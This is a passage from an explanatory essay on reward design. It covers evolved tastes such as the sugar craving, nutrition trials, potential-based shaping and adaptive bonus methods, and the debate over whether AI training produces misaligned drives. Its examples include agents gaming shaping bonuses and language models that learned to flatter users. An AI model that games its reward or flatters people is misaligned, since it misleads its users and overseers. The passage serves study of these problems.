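A person with this reward is undecided in exactly the situations where eating and refusing are equally good on average. The best *y* is zero only if eating and refusing really are equally good, on average, whenever the person estimates that they are. Someone who interprets every signal correctly meets this condition, which agrees with Sorg's result that an unlimited agent needs no separate reward. But a person can also meet it while misjudging the easy cases, because errors there don't change what they do.

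The reward for eating therefore makes up for the part of food's value that the person fails to see in close decisions, rather than measuring how valuable food is. Suppose that when the person estimates the advantage of eating at δ, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If they estimate it at 0.4, it is really 0.3, so they are too optimistic. But if they estimate it at −0.1, it is really 0.05, and they wrongly refuse. The best *y* is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A reward that makes the person eat more therefore helps them even if they overestimate the value of food most of the time.

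If the estimates were less informative, so that the true advantage averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best reward would be 1, as large as the reward for success. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this with blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds because they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that not blinking is wise.

Such rewards also exist because they give a person more results to learn from. Samuelson and Swinkels cite Robson, who argued that someone rewarded only for descendants would have too few. A person has a handful of children but eats thousands of meals. The queen bonus helped a chess program in the same way, by providing feedback before the end of the game.

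### A taste that helps a guesser and misleads an expert

One of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples lets us calculate what happens to this reward when the eater becomes better informed. The chance of success after eating, *p*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the eater knows it exactly. The chance of success without eating, *q*, is always 1/3, but the eater's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. This eater, the guesser, overestimates *q* on average. The guesser's best reward for eating is *y* = 1/3.

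Suppose eating gives a 50 percent chance of success and the guesser estimates the chance without eating at 70 percent. Without the taste, the guesser refuses and has a 33 percent chance. The taste adds 0.33 to the value of eating, raising it from 0.50 to 0.83, which is more than 0.70, so the guesser eats and has a 50 percent chance. The taste also causes some mistakes, though it prevents more harm than it causes. For example, if eating gives a 20 percent chance and the guesser estimates the alternative at 40 percent, the taste makes the guesser eat when refusing would have been better.

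Suppose an expert knows that *q* is 1/3. Without the taste, the expert eats whenever *p* is above 1/3 and always makes the better choice. With the taste, the expert eats whenever *p* + 1/3 is above 1/3, which is always the case, so the expert eats even when almost certain that the food will be fatal.

To compare the results, let *a*(*p*) be the probability that a person eats when the chance of success after eating is *p*. The average success rate is

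q + ∫ a(p)(p − q) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

For a guesser without the taste, *a*(*p*) = *p*, because the random estimate falls below *p* with probability *p*. The integral is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, which gives a success rate of 1/2. The other rates follow in the same way.

| Eater | Success without the taste | Success with the taste |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Expert | 55.6% | 50.0% |

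The taste raises the guesser's success rate by 2.5 points and lowers the expert's by 5.6. The expert would do better with the plain objective, so the taste has failed by the earlier definition. With the taste, the expert even does worse than the guesser, so knowledge lowers the designer's return if the reward stays the same. This is because the guesser's random errors sometimes stopped it from eating bad food, and the expert has no such errors to stop it.

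A weaker taste for sugar would harm the expert less, and an expert who also had to guess at *p* would still need some correction. Samuelson and Swinkels kept the example simple by making the eater perfectly informed about one option and ignorant about the other. The gaps in people's real knowledge of nutrition aren't divided so neatly.

### Why food within reach is harder to resist

Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why people find it harder to resist food that is in front of them. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of a particular hunting trip but little about the chance of a famine next year. The hunter should therefore rely more on their own judgement when deciding whether to hunt than when deciding whether to eat meat that is already available. A single reward for meat has to be a compromise, because a strong one makes hunters take too many risks and a weak one makes them turn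 down meals too readily.

Evolution can avoid this compromise by adding an unpleasant feeling when a person leaves visible food uneaten. In one numerical example, the best reward for eating is 0.125, and the best penalty for refusing visible food is 0.25. The total incentive to eat is therefore 0.375 when the food is visible and 0.125 when it is not. The food's average value is the same in both situations, but its value varies more when it is out of sight, so the person's information about it is more useful there.

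A reward that depends on what is in view would explain why people put nuts away before dinner. They are happiest with the nuts out of sight, less happy eating them, and least happy looking at them without eating. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that such a reward can lead to better decisions in the environment it evolved for, so this inner conflict is not simply a mistake of evolution or a result of modern surroundings.

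They make a related argument about fear. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in 1,000 and gives the others no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two people in 1,000 and makes the rest very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous on the first try, but a person who survives it learns to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp every day gets no such warning before a fatal bite. Evolution should therefore produce a stronger fear of snakes that persists even when a person believes a swamp is safe.

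A person can eat too much sugar for decades before developing heart disease, so experience gives them little reason to stop. Refined sugar has also been cheap for too short a time for evolution to produce an aversion to it.

### Sugar, processing and calories

Modern diets differ from older ones in several ways at once, so showing that the taste for sugar now does harm takes some care. The best-known experiment tested the effects of processing. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues kept 20 adults in a research clinic in Maryland for four weeks. Each spent two weeks on a diet of ultra-processed foods and two weeks on an unprocessed diet, in random order. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* describes how the researchers served twice as much food as each person was likely to need and weighed what was left. The two diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and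 salt.

*Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that participants ate about 500 calories more per day on the ultra-processed diet and gained about 0.9 kilograms in two weeks. Both diets offered the same amount of sugar, so a difference in the sugar offered cannot explain the extra eating. Participants also rated the two diets as equally pleasant, according to *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*. The trial is good evidence that something about processed food makes people eat too much, but it doesn't show that the taste for sweetness is responsible.

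The two later analyses of Hall's data also suggest that people have a better guide to what to eat than a simple craving for energy. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* finds that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* attributes part of the lower intake on the unprocessed diet to what it calls human nutritional intelligence. If so, food processing may interfere with several internal signals.

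In a longer trial, UPDATE, 55 adults with overweight or obesity spent eight weeks on each kind of diet, both of which followed British nutritional guidelines. They lost about 2 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 percent on the ultra-processed one. The difference is in the same direction as in Hall's trial, but people lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* likewise warns against using Hall's short trial to predict weight over many years.

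The clearest evidence about sugar itself comes from the end of rationing in Britain. The government limited how much sugar people could buy until September 1953, and average consumption roughly doubled soon after. Children conceived a few years apart therefore had very different amounts of sugar early in life. When Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024) compared them in late middle age, rationing in the first 1,000 days after conception was associated with about a 35 percent lower risk of type 2 diabetes and a 20 percent lower risk of high blood pressure.

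*Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* (2025) applied the same method to heart disease. People who lived under rationing from before birth until they were one or two years old later had a 20 percent lower risk of cardiovascular disease than people who never did. Their risk of a heart attack was 25 percent lower and their risk of a stroke 31 percent lower. Those who developed cardiovascular disease did so about two and a half years later than people who had never lived under rationing.

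The children's birth dates were not randomly assigned, so the researchers checked for other causes. Rationing had no apparent effect on cataracts or osteoarthritis, which sugar should not influence much. Risks also barely differed by birth date in comparison groups born over the same period who had never experienced rationing. However, other foods came off the ration within a year of sugar, and people who eat less sugar may also take in fewer calories, so the studies cannot entirely separate the effect of sugar from the effects of other foods and total calories.

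These findings show that too much sugar early in life probably does lasting harm. They aren't evidence that a taste for sugar misled people who knew better, because a fetus doesn't choose its diet and few parents in the 1950s knew about these risks.

### Sweetness without sugar

Researchers can use non-caloric sweeteners to separate sweet taste from energy. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reviews three recent European research projects that did this.

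In the first, SWEET, adults lost weight for two months and then tried to keep it off for a year. One group used sweeteners in place of sugar, and the other avoided sweeteners. After the year, the sweetener group was an average of 7.2 kilograms below its starting weight, and the other group was 5.6 kilograms below. The sweetener group had cut its sugar intake by about twice as much. The two groups did not differ significantly in body fat or waist size.

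The second project, SWITCH, compared sugar-free sweetened drinks with water in a year-long weight-loss programme. The group given sweetened drinks lost 7.5 kilograms and the group given water lost 6.1. The difference of 1.4 kilograms was below the 1.5 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest that would matter clinically. Sweet taste without sugar therefore did not measurably reduce weight loss.

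The third, Sweet Tooth, tested whether eating sweet things makes people like sweetness more. For six months, sweet-tasting foods supplied 10 to 15 percent of one group's energy, 25 to 30 percent of another's and 40 to 45 percent of the last group's. The foods contained both sugar and sweeteners. At the end, the groups did not differ in how much they liked sweetness, how much they ate or how much they weighed.

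*Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* reports that a day of mostly sweet food tended to make people want savoury snacks the next day, and that cutting down on sweet foods for three to six months did not reduce the preference for sweetness. *Declining trends in sweetness of the diet in the United Kingdom* reports that the total sweetness of the British diet fell between 2008 and 2019 while body weight generally rose.

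The World Health Organization nevertheless advises people to make their whole diet less sweet and not to use sweeteners to control weight. Čad and colleagues explain that such guidelines rely more on observational studies, which often link sweeteners to obesity and disease. People who are already overweight may be more likely to choose sweeteners, which would produce such a link even if sweeteners were harmless. Trials avoid this problem, but they are shorter and often recruit people who want to lose weight.

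Commercial interests are another reason for caution. One of Čad's co-authors works for Cargill, a company that sells sweeteners. The nutrition researcher Marion Nestle included the Sweet Tooth trial in *Industry-funded study of the week* (2026), part of her series on industry-funded research.

If the trials are right, the reward for sweetness hardly changes in adults, whatever they eat. This is what one would expect if evolution fixed the reward in advance, and it means that eating fewer sweet foods would do little to weaken it. *Preference sweet cannot be easily unlearned*, from Wageningen University & Research, which took part in the trial, suggests that more of the responsibility may therefore lie with the food industry and the rest of people's surroundings.

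### A more capable eater or a changed food supply

Unlike in most of the earlier cases, the agent with a taste for sugar has hardly changed. A person today has roughly the same brain as a forager 20,000 years ago and does not plan much further ahead when choosing a snack. The food supply has changed far more. Farmers now grow sugar cane and sugar beet, factories refine the sugar, and food companies design products people will want to buy.

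The model of the guesser and the expert can show the difference between the two kinds of change. If food becomes so plentiful that the chance of success without eating on a given occasion rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the guesser still estimates this chance at random, and the taste for food is still worth 1/3.

| World | Eater | Success without the taste | Success with the taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food is scarce | Guesser | 50.0% | 52.5% |
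| Food is scarce | Expert | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Food is plentiful | Guesser | 66.7% | 59.9% |
| Food is plentiful | Expert | 72.2% | 66.7% |

When food is plentiful, the taste for sugar harms both eaters, so a change in the environment alone can make a useful reward harmful. Samuelson and Swinkels' formula for this kind of example, *y* = 1 − 2*q*, now gives −1/3 as the best reward for the guesser, which is a mild disgust.

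When food is scarce, knowledge lowers the success rate of an eater with a taste for sugar from 52.5 to 50 percent. When food is plentiful, it raises the rate from 59.9 to 66.7 percent, because the expert knows that skipping a meal is fairly safe. If modern life resembles the world with plentiful food, people suffer from their taste for sugar because their surroundings have changed, and knowing more about nutrition helps them.

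The main argument for calling it a capability failure is that people changed the food supply themselves. Nobody could refine sugar alone, but each generation passed on some of what it had learned. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates how fast this happens. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On these figures, evolution could not have adjusted the taste for sugar fast enough to keep up with the sugar industry.

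If the agent is humanity as a whole, its capability has risen enormously, and it has used that capability to produce more of what its members find rewarding. Yudkowsky and Soares take roughly this view when they write that human desires diverge from their evolutionary purpose with more intelligence and more technological options. But a person can buy a chocolate bar without knowing how to make one, so for that person the new capability is part of the environment. It seems most accurate to say that the taste for sugar fails because the environment changed, as a result of humanity's growing capability.

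The taste for sugar has also not clearly failed by evolution's standard of reproductive success. Heart disease and type 2 diabetes usually develop after people have had their children, so they harm health more than reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a person who ate only the tastiest foods would find it harder to attract a partner and have children, but few people eat that way. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been a huge success by the same standard.

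That argument shows that humans as a whole do well, but not that their present rewards are the best ones for them. Showing that would require a comparison with people who have modern knowledge and want only descendants, and no such people exist. They would probably have far more children than most people do now, though contraception would account for more of the difference than sugar.

People also differ from the earlier foraging agents and game players, which maximised whatever reward they had. A person can understand that a craving is a poor guide and act on that knowledge, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote. People keep sweets out of the house, follow diets, replace sugar with sweeteners and take drugs such as semaglutide, which imitates a gut hormone and reduces appetite. Governments tax sugary drinks. These measures often fail, but they show that people care about other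 things besides sugar.

Samuelson and Swinkels recommend treating a craving as evidence of what was useful in the past. A pregnant woman may do well to trust her food cravings and aversions, because the needs of a fetus have changed little. Someone with an urge to gain 20 pounds before winter should ignore it, because the conditions that made the extra weight useful have changed.

### The dispute over evolution and AI

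Yudkowsky and Soares use the taste for sugar in an argument that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but it produced people who want sweet food, friendship and much else. While people had few options, wanting these things led to roughly the same behaviour as wanting descendants would have. Technology then let people have the pleasures without leaving descendants. Developers train AI systems by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process also keeps whatever drives lead to good behaviour in training, and that a more powerful AI would pursue those drives in ways its developers did not foresee.

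They cite language models that flatter their users as an early example. Training often rewarded flattery, and they think the models acquired something like an urge to flatter, which can do serious harm when a user is losing touch with reality.

Part of the argument is that such drives are hard to predict. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson summarises the book as claiming that nobody could easily have predicted a liking for ice cream or sucralose from knowing how humans evolved. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who know that humans evolved to want fat, sugar and salt, and who might predict that people's favourite food would be bear fat with honey and salt flakes. *And it was surprisingly good* describes trying the dish and enjoying it. The aliens would therefore have been right about the kind of food people like, though not about what they buy.

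Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to the comparison itself. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope argues that evolution shapes a person's desires only indirectly, through genes that determine how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person then learns what to want from their own experience. When people eat ice cream, circuits in their brains reward them for it, so they come to want more. Pope concludes that AI developers should not reward a system for bad actions.

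In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope adds that modern people grew up in the modern environment and learned from it, unlike foragers moved into a new one. Comparing modern people with foragers is therefore like comparing two separate training runs, which tells developers little about how a single trained system will behave in new situations. Pope also points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have selected brains that valued it. An AI system, by contrast, will probably have some concept of human values while its developers are still training it.

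Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Evolution can influence the brain only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network. They consider gradient descent closer to human learning, which gives more predictable results than evolution. For example, a child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

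Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this description but not the conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* notes that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so evolution had to find simple solutions. The simplest way to make people seem like good friends was often to make them real friends. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate patterns, so it can train an AI to make friendly conversation without making it friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that understanding human values would lead an AI to share them, since an AI can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. On this view, the differences between evolution and training give developers less reason for confidence.

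*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's more general claim that we should stop citing evolution at all once we understand why something happened in human evolution and know that the cause is absent from AI development. The response argues that this standard would require people to give up most arguments from past cases.

Pope's account of ice cream seems right, and it makes the example weaker evidence of inner misalignment, because a person who eats ice cream is pursuing exactly what the brain rewards. But it also makes the taste for sugar a better example of a reward that no longer suits its agent's situation, since the reward evolved under one set of conditions and people still inherit it under another.

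Some AI research, including Zheng and colleagues' work on learned rewards, has the same two-level structure. Pope thinks developers are very unlikely to copy evolution's extreme version, in which the inner learner does billions of times as much learning as the outer process and nobody supervises it. A developer could still cause the same problem on a smaller scale by training the next model with a reward that worked for the previous one.

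*Sharp left turn discourse* describes one way such a change could happen. It argues that today's language models gain knowledge mostly during training, and that a future system able to keep learning by itself might come from a new training run with a better learning algorithm. Evidence that a reward was safe for the earlier models would then come from systems that learn differently from the new one.

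Pope's advice not to reward bad actions also depends on recognising them in time. Pope concedes that this isn't easy, because developers often use reward functions that were themselves trained, and don't know exactly what those functions reward. For example, a user who approves of a flattering answer may not realise it is bad, and a more capable model can write flattery that is harder to recognise.

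## Adjusting or cancelling a bonus as the agent improves

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a goal. To help it learn, they gave it a small bonus for moving towards the goal. According to Sorg, before they added a penalty for moving away, the bicycle went in circles and did not reach the goal. It could collect the bonus while moving towards the goal and lose nothing while moving away.

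Such a bonus can suit a poor rider but mislead a good one. As a simplified example, suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal, and each step takes it 5 metres closer or 5 metres further away. The designer gives 10 points for reaching the goal and a bonus of 0.5 for each step towards it. Riding straight to the goal takes 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth 17.4 points, 8.3 from the goal and 9.1 from bonuses, while endlessly riding two steps closer and two steps back is worth 25.3.

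However, circling takes 114 steps to earn more reward than riding straight to the goal. A rider that always falls off sooner than that does best by heading for the goal, but one that never falls does best by circling. With the goal reward alone, the rider that never falls would also head for the goal, so the bonus has failed by the earlier definition.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

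F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back.

To see why circling no longer pays, add up the extra rewards over *N* steps, discounting each one. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens to every state in between, leaving

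γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The first term shrinks to zero if the agent carries on forever, and if the attempt ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Since every course of action from that state earns the same extra reward, adding it can't change which one is best.

For the bicycle, let the potential be minus one tenth of the distance to the goal in metres, so it is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first lap of the circle earns 0.595, 0.590, −0.405 and −0.400, which add up to slightly more than zero. But riding in circles forever earns 10 points in total, exactly as much as the straight ride.

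| Route | Goal reward only | With the simple bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 8.3 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| In circles forever | 0 | 25.3 | 10.0 |

The straight ride now wins by 8.3 points, the same margin as with no bonus.

Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form always preserves the best behaviour, and that no other form is guaranteed to without further assumptions about the environment. They traced some well-known reward-shaping bugs to bonuses that lack this form, and gave methods for building potentials from distances or subgoals.

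### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the best possible behaviour, which a limited agent may never reach. Suppose the chess program's potential is *b* for each queen it has captured. It receives *b* when it takes a queen and loses it again when the game ends. A program that can search to the end of the game now chooses a win without the queen over a draw with it, even if *b* is 5.

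But a program that searches only three moves ahead may now pass up a win. Suppose it has already taken a queen and can give checkmate within three moves. If *b* is 5, checkmate is worth 1 − 5 = −4, while playing on appears to be worth 0, so the program plays on. If *b* is 0.1, checkmate is worth 0.9 and the program chooses it. A large *b* in potential-based form therefore misleads the weak program, whereas in the original bonus it misled mainly the strong one.

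Sorg proved that, for a planner with limited foresight, a potential-based reward has the same effect as scoring each sequence of actions with an added estimate of the value of the last state the planner looks ahead to. Chess programs have long used such estimates. If short foresight is the planner's only limit, a potential equal to the true long-run value of each state makes it behave optimally, so no other reward can do better.

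Planners with other limits may need a different kind of reward. A potential-based reward adds the same amount to any two routes with the same start, end and length, so it can't steer the agent away from a place where its calculations go wrong. The foraging agent that couldn't see its food is an extreme case. It planned without limit, so potential-based rewards would have cancelled within its plans, however wrong its model was, and it would still have eaten almost nothing. The recency bonus, by contrast, got it out of the places where it was stuck.

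Even with perfect potentials, a planner can do worse when it looks further ahead. Sorg tested this in a small maze with a planner that sampled only two possible outcomes of each action. With the true long-run values as potentials, the planner scored higher when it looked one step ahead than when it looked three. The potentials accounted for rewards beyond the planner's horizon, but they couldn't correct the sampling errors that built up over a longer plan. This is one of the few experiments that kept the reward the same while increasing the agent's foresight.

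For a Q-learner like the simulated fisher, however, a potential-based reward is equivalent to starting with different value estimates, as Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003. Good potentials give the agent a head start and bad ones slow it down, but both effects wear off as the agent learns. This makes the method fairly safe for an agent that will eventually learn the task, but less useful for one that needs permanent help.

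Other learners, called *policy-gradient* learners, adjust the probabilities of their actions directly. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the average update of a basic policy-gradient learner unchanged and can make individual updates more variable. From any state *s* onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so they contain no information about which action is better.

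### Cancelling a novelty bonus

Ng and colleagues' formula uses a fixed potential for each state, whereas a novelty bonus depends on what the agent has done before. A designer can still cancel such a bonus by subtracting the sum of the agent's bonuses at the end of each attempt, so that every course of action earns a total bonus of zero.

With discounting, a later deduction has to be larger than the original bonus to cancel it. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of 2.7 on the hundredth step, or about 23,000 on the thousandth. Deducting each bonus soon after the agent earns it avoids such large amounts, but a planner that anticipates the deduction has little reason to pursue the bonus.

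The correction that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested in grid worlds had the same aim. On the larger map with a key and a door, slightly more agents learned the task with the corrected count bonus than with the ordinary one. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that a bonus can help an agent explore even if later deductions cancel it. An agent that hasn't yet learned to expect the deductions still responds to the bonuses.

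### Adjusting the reward of a planner

Cancelling a bonus limits the harm it can do but doesn't fit it to the agent. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis instead adjusted the reward while the agent was running. Their method, *policy gradient for reward design*, applies to planners whose reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the agent has just eaten and how long ago it last visited a place. It changes the weights without changing the planner.

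At each step, the agent plans with its current weights and picks an action partly at random, favouring actions with higher values. The method then works out how a small change in each weight would have altered the probability of that action. It keeps a fading record of these effects, *z*, and updates the weights θ:

z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

θ ← θ + αrz

μ(a) is the probability of the chosen action, ∇ is its rate of change with respect to each weight, β sets how slowly the record fades, and α is the step size. *r* is the designer's reward, not the agent's. If the agent gets a worm after a series of actions, the method therefore shifts the weights to make those actions more likely.

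The calculation closely resembles planning, so the agent can do both together, and the extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weights settle at a point that is typically a local optimum, which may not be the best reward overall. The proof also requires the step size to shrink over time. A designer who upgrades the planner after the step size has shrunk would probably have to increase it again, or the reward would adapt very slowly.

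In the three-corridor foraging world, the researchers gave the reward a separate weight for every combination of observation and action. Agents at every tested planning depth, from zero to six steps, approached the best possible score. The researchers then gave the agents a false map that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long. Agents that planned ahead learned more slowly than those that didn't plan at all, but all eventually reached the best score.

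Sorg later extended the method to *UCT*, a planner that samples many lines of play and averages their results. Early samples include poor moves, which distort the averages. Sorg tested the extended method in Othello, a board game with an estimated 10²⁸ positions. Black learned a reward over 50,000 games, while White used a fixed reward for winning. Both players planned to the same depth and sampled 100 lines of play before each move.

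Black's reward had one weight for each of the 64 squares, depending on whose piece was there. In the potential-based version, a sample line earned only the difference between its first and last positions. In the unrestricted version, it earned the weighted total of every position along the way. The results depended on how far the players looked ahead:

- **2 moves:** The unrestricted reward did no better than the potential-based ones. The lines were too short for the route to matter much.
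- **16 moves:** The unrestricted reward beat all the potential-based ones. When Sorg then matched this player against the two-move White, it averaged 0.94 points per game, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. The two-move Black had averaged 0.88 against the same opponent with potentials learned from self-play.
- **32 moves:** The best unrestricted reward and the best potential-based one were statistically tied. Sorg suggests that 100 samples were too few for lines this long, so neither kind of reward could correct the errors.

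In the two longer tests, one set of potentials improved at first and then got worse. The algorithm that produced it estimated the true value of each position without accounting for the planner's errors. Policy gradient for reward design improved steadily with both kinds of reward because it evaluated them by the games the planner won.

Sorg tuned a new reward at each depth, so these results don't show how the 16-move reward would work for a 32-move planner. Sorg also leaves open whether the computing power used to tune a reward would do more good if used to improve the planner.

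### Learning a reward alongside the behaviour

A learning agent's behaviour changes, so its reward has to change too. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) trained two neural networks together, one to choose actions and the other to produce an intrinsic reward for each action in each situation. It came before the study of lifetime rewards by Zheng, Oh and colleagues described earlier.

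After each batch of experience, the method first updates the action network to increase the sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward. It then asks how a different intrinsic reward would have changed that update, and whether the change would have led to more task reward. With θ for the action network's parameters, η for the reward network's, and α and β now as the step sizes of the two updates, these are

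θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of task reward plus intrinsic reward)

η′ = η + β × (gradient of task reward at θ′) × (effect of η on θ′).

The second update uses only the task reward, so it favors intrinsic rewards that improve the designer's measure. The method's main drawbacks are that it needs a second set of networks about as large as the first and extra computation to trace one update through the other. It also accounts for a reward's effect over only one update, so it could miss a reward whose benefits take longer to appear.

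Zheng and colleagues compared this agent with the same learner using only the task reward. The agent with the learned reward scored higher on all 15 Atari games they tried, by more than 10 percent on nine of them. But they chose games in which the task-reward learner already did well and still had room to improve. They also tested up to 24 combinations of settings for each game and reported the best, so part of the gain may come from this extra tuning.

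They did no such per-task tuning in a second test, in which five simulated robots received their task reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance on four tasks and worsened it on Ant, a four-legged robot. When the researchers trained the action network on the learned reward alone, it did about as well as with both rewards on three tasks, better on one and worse on one. The learned reward must therefore have contained a good deal of information about the task.

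BARFI, a method by Gupta and colleagues, starts from a hint the designer supplies, such as a bonus for moving fast. It learns how much weight to give the hint and the task reward in each state, and can add a further reward of its own. An inner process trains the agent on the combined reward until its behaviour settles. An outer process then adjusts the weights to increase the task reward that the settled behaviour earns. The outer process also favours rewards that work with a low discount factor, because these give the agent useful feedback quickly.

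Repeating the whole inner training for every small change in the weights would take a lot of computation. BARFI instead estimates how the final behaviour would shift if the weights changed, using the fact that the average training update is zero once training has settled. The estimate relies on approximations, but the time and memory it needs grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

In one test, an agent in a grid world received 100 points for reaching the goal and 50 for each visit to the central square. As with the bicycle, the bonus could lead the agent to keep circling the centre. BARFI learned to penalise entering the central square, so the agent went to the goal.

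The table compares BARFI with two other ways of using a hint. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 500 is a perfect score. The hint rewarded the agent for copying either a good controller or a bad one. In Mountain Car, where the best score is about 1, the hint rewarded either a known good strategy or high speed, which is only loosely related to success.

| Use of the hint | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | Mountain Car, good hint | Mountain Car, speed hint |
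|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added to the task reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Modelled on potential-based shaping | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding the hint directly worked slightly better than BARFI in CartPole when the hint was good, but it failed badly when the hint was bad. The last row isn't a fair test of potential-based shaping, because these hints depend on the agent's actions and Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers only potentials that depend on the state. An agent that always follows a good hint worth 1 point receives a small penalty at each step, 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

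### Keeping a bonus from lowering the task score

A simpler approach than changing the reward in detail, as these methods do, is to keep the bonus as it is and adjust only its weight. Chen and colleagues did this with Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). They started from the constraint that an agent pursuing both the task reward and the bonus must earn as much task reward as the best agent pursuing the task reward alone.

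Nobody knows in advance how much that best agent would earn, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward to stand in for it. The first policy, the mixed one, maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus.

Here α is a weight that EIPO adjusts during training. A higher α makes the bonus count for less. At intervals, EIPO estimates how much task reward each policy earns and updates the weight:

α ← α − β × (task reward of mixed policy − task reward of task-only policy)

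Suppose α is 1, the step size β is 0.1, and the mixed policy earns 10 points while the task-only policy earns 14. Then α rises to 1.4, and the bonus's weight falls from half to about 0.42 of the task reward's weight. If the scores had been reversed, α would have fallen to 0.6. A bonus that never fades on its own, such as the one from a noisy television, can therefore still lose its influence when it starts to lower the agent's score.

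The two policies take turns playing, and each learns from the games the other plays. This saves data and lets the task-only policy benefit from what the mixed policy discovers. But the method assumes that the two behave similarly, and they share most of a neural network. The task-only policy therefore differs from a separate agent trained without a bonus.

On the small map where moving dots had distracted an agent from its goal, α fell for about the first half million steps, so the agent explored more. α levelled off once the agent had found the goal, then rose after about a million steps as the agent concentrated on the task. EIPO outscored both the agent with a fixed bonus and the agent with none.

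Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with random network distillation on 61 Atari games. They estimated a 65 percent chance (confidence interval 62 to 67 percent) that it would outscore an agent without a bonus, compared with 49 percent for a fixed bonus weight. In the games where the fixed bonus helped, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than the fixed bonus's, but the difference was well within the margin of error. EIPO therefore seems to remove much of the harm from the bonus while keeping its benefits.

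The researchers also tried several fixed weights for individual games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. EIPO still did better, which suggests that the best weight changes during training.

A *decay schedule* takes less computation. The designer reduces the weight steadily over a set number of updates, without a second policy or a comparison of scores. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a decay schedule worked better than a constant weight, but EIPO had a 59 percent chance of outscoring the decay schedule. In most games α rose during training, which roughly matches what a decay schedule would do, but in a few it fell. In Carnival, for example, α fell late in training while the score jumped, when a decay schedule would have left the agent little reason to explore.

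A schedule depends on the designer's guess about how fast the agent will learn. If a better learning algorithm lets the agent master the task in half the time, the bonus will keep distracting it for the other half. If the agent has a permanent limit, like the forager that couldn't see its food, the schedule will remove help it still needs. EIPO responds to the agent's results, so it could adapt in both cases, though the researchers didn't test it on agents that were upgraded during training.

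EIPO has its own settings, including the starting value of α and the step size. The same values worked across all 61 games with random network distillation, but gains were less consistent in preliminary tests with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reward may be worse than random network distillation, or that EIPO's settings need to suit the bonus.

### Measuring the designer's objective during training

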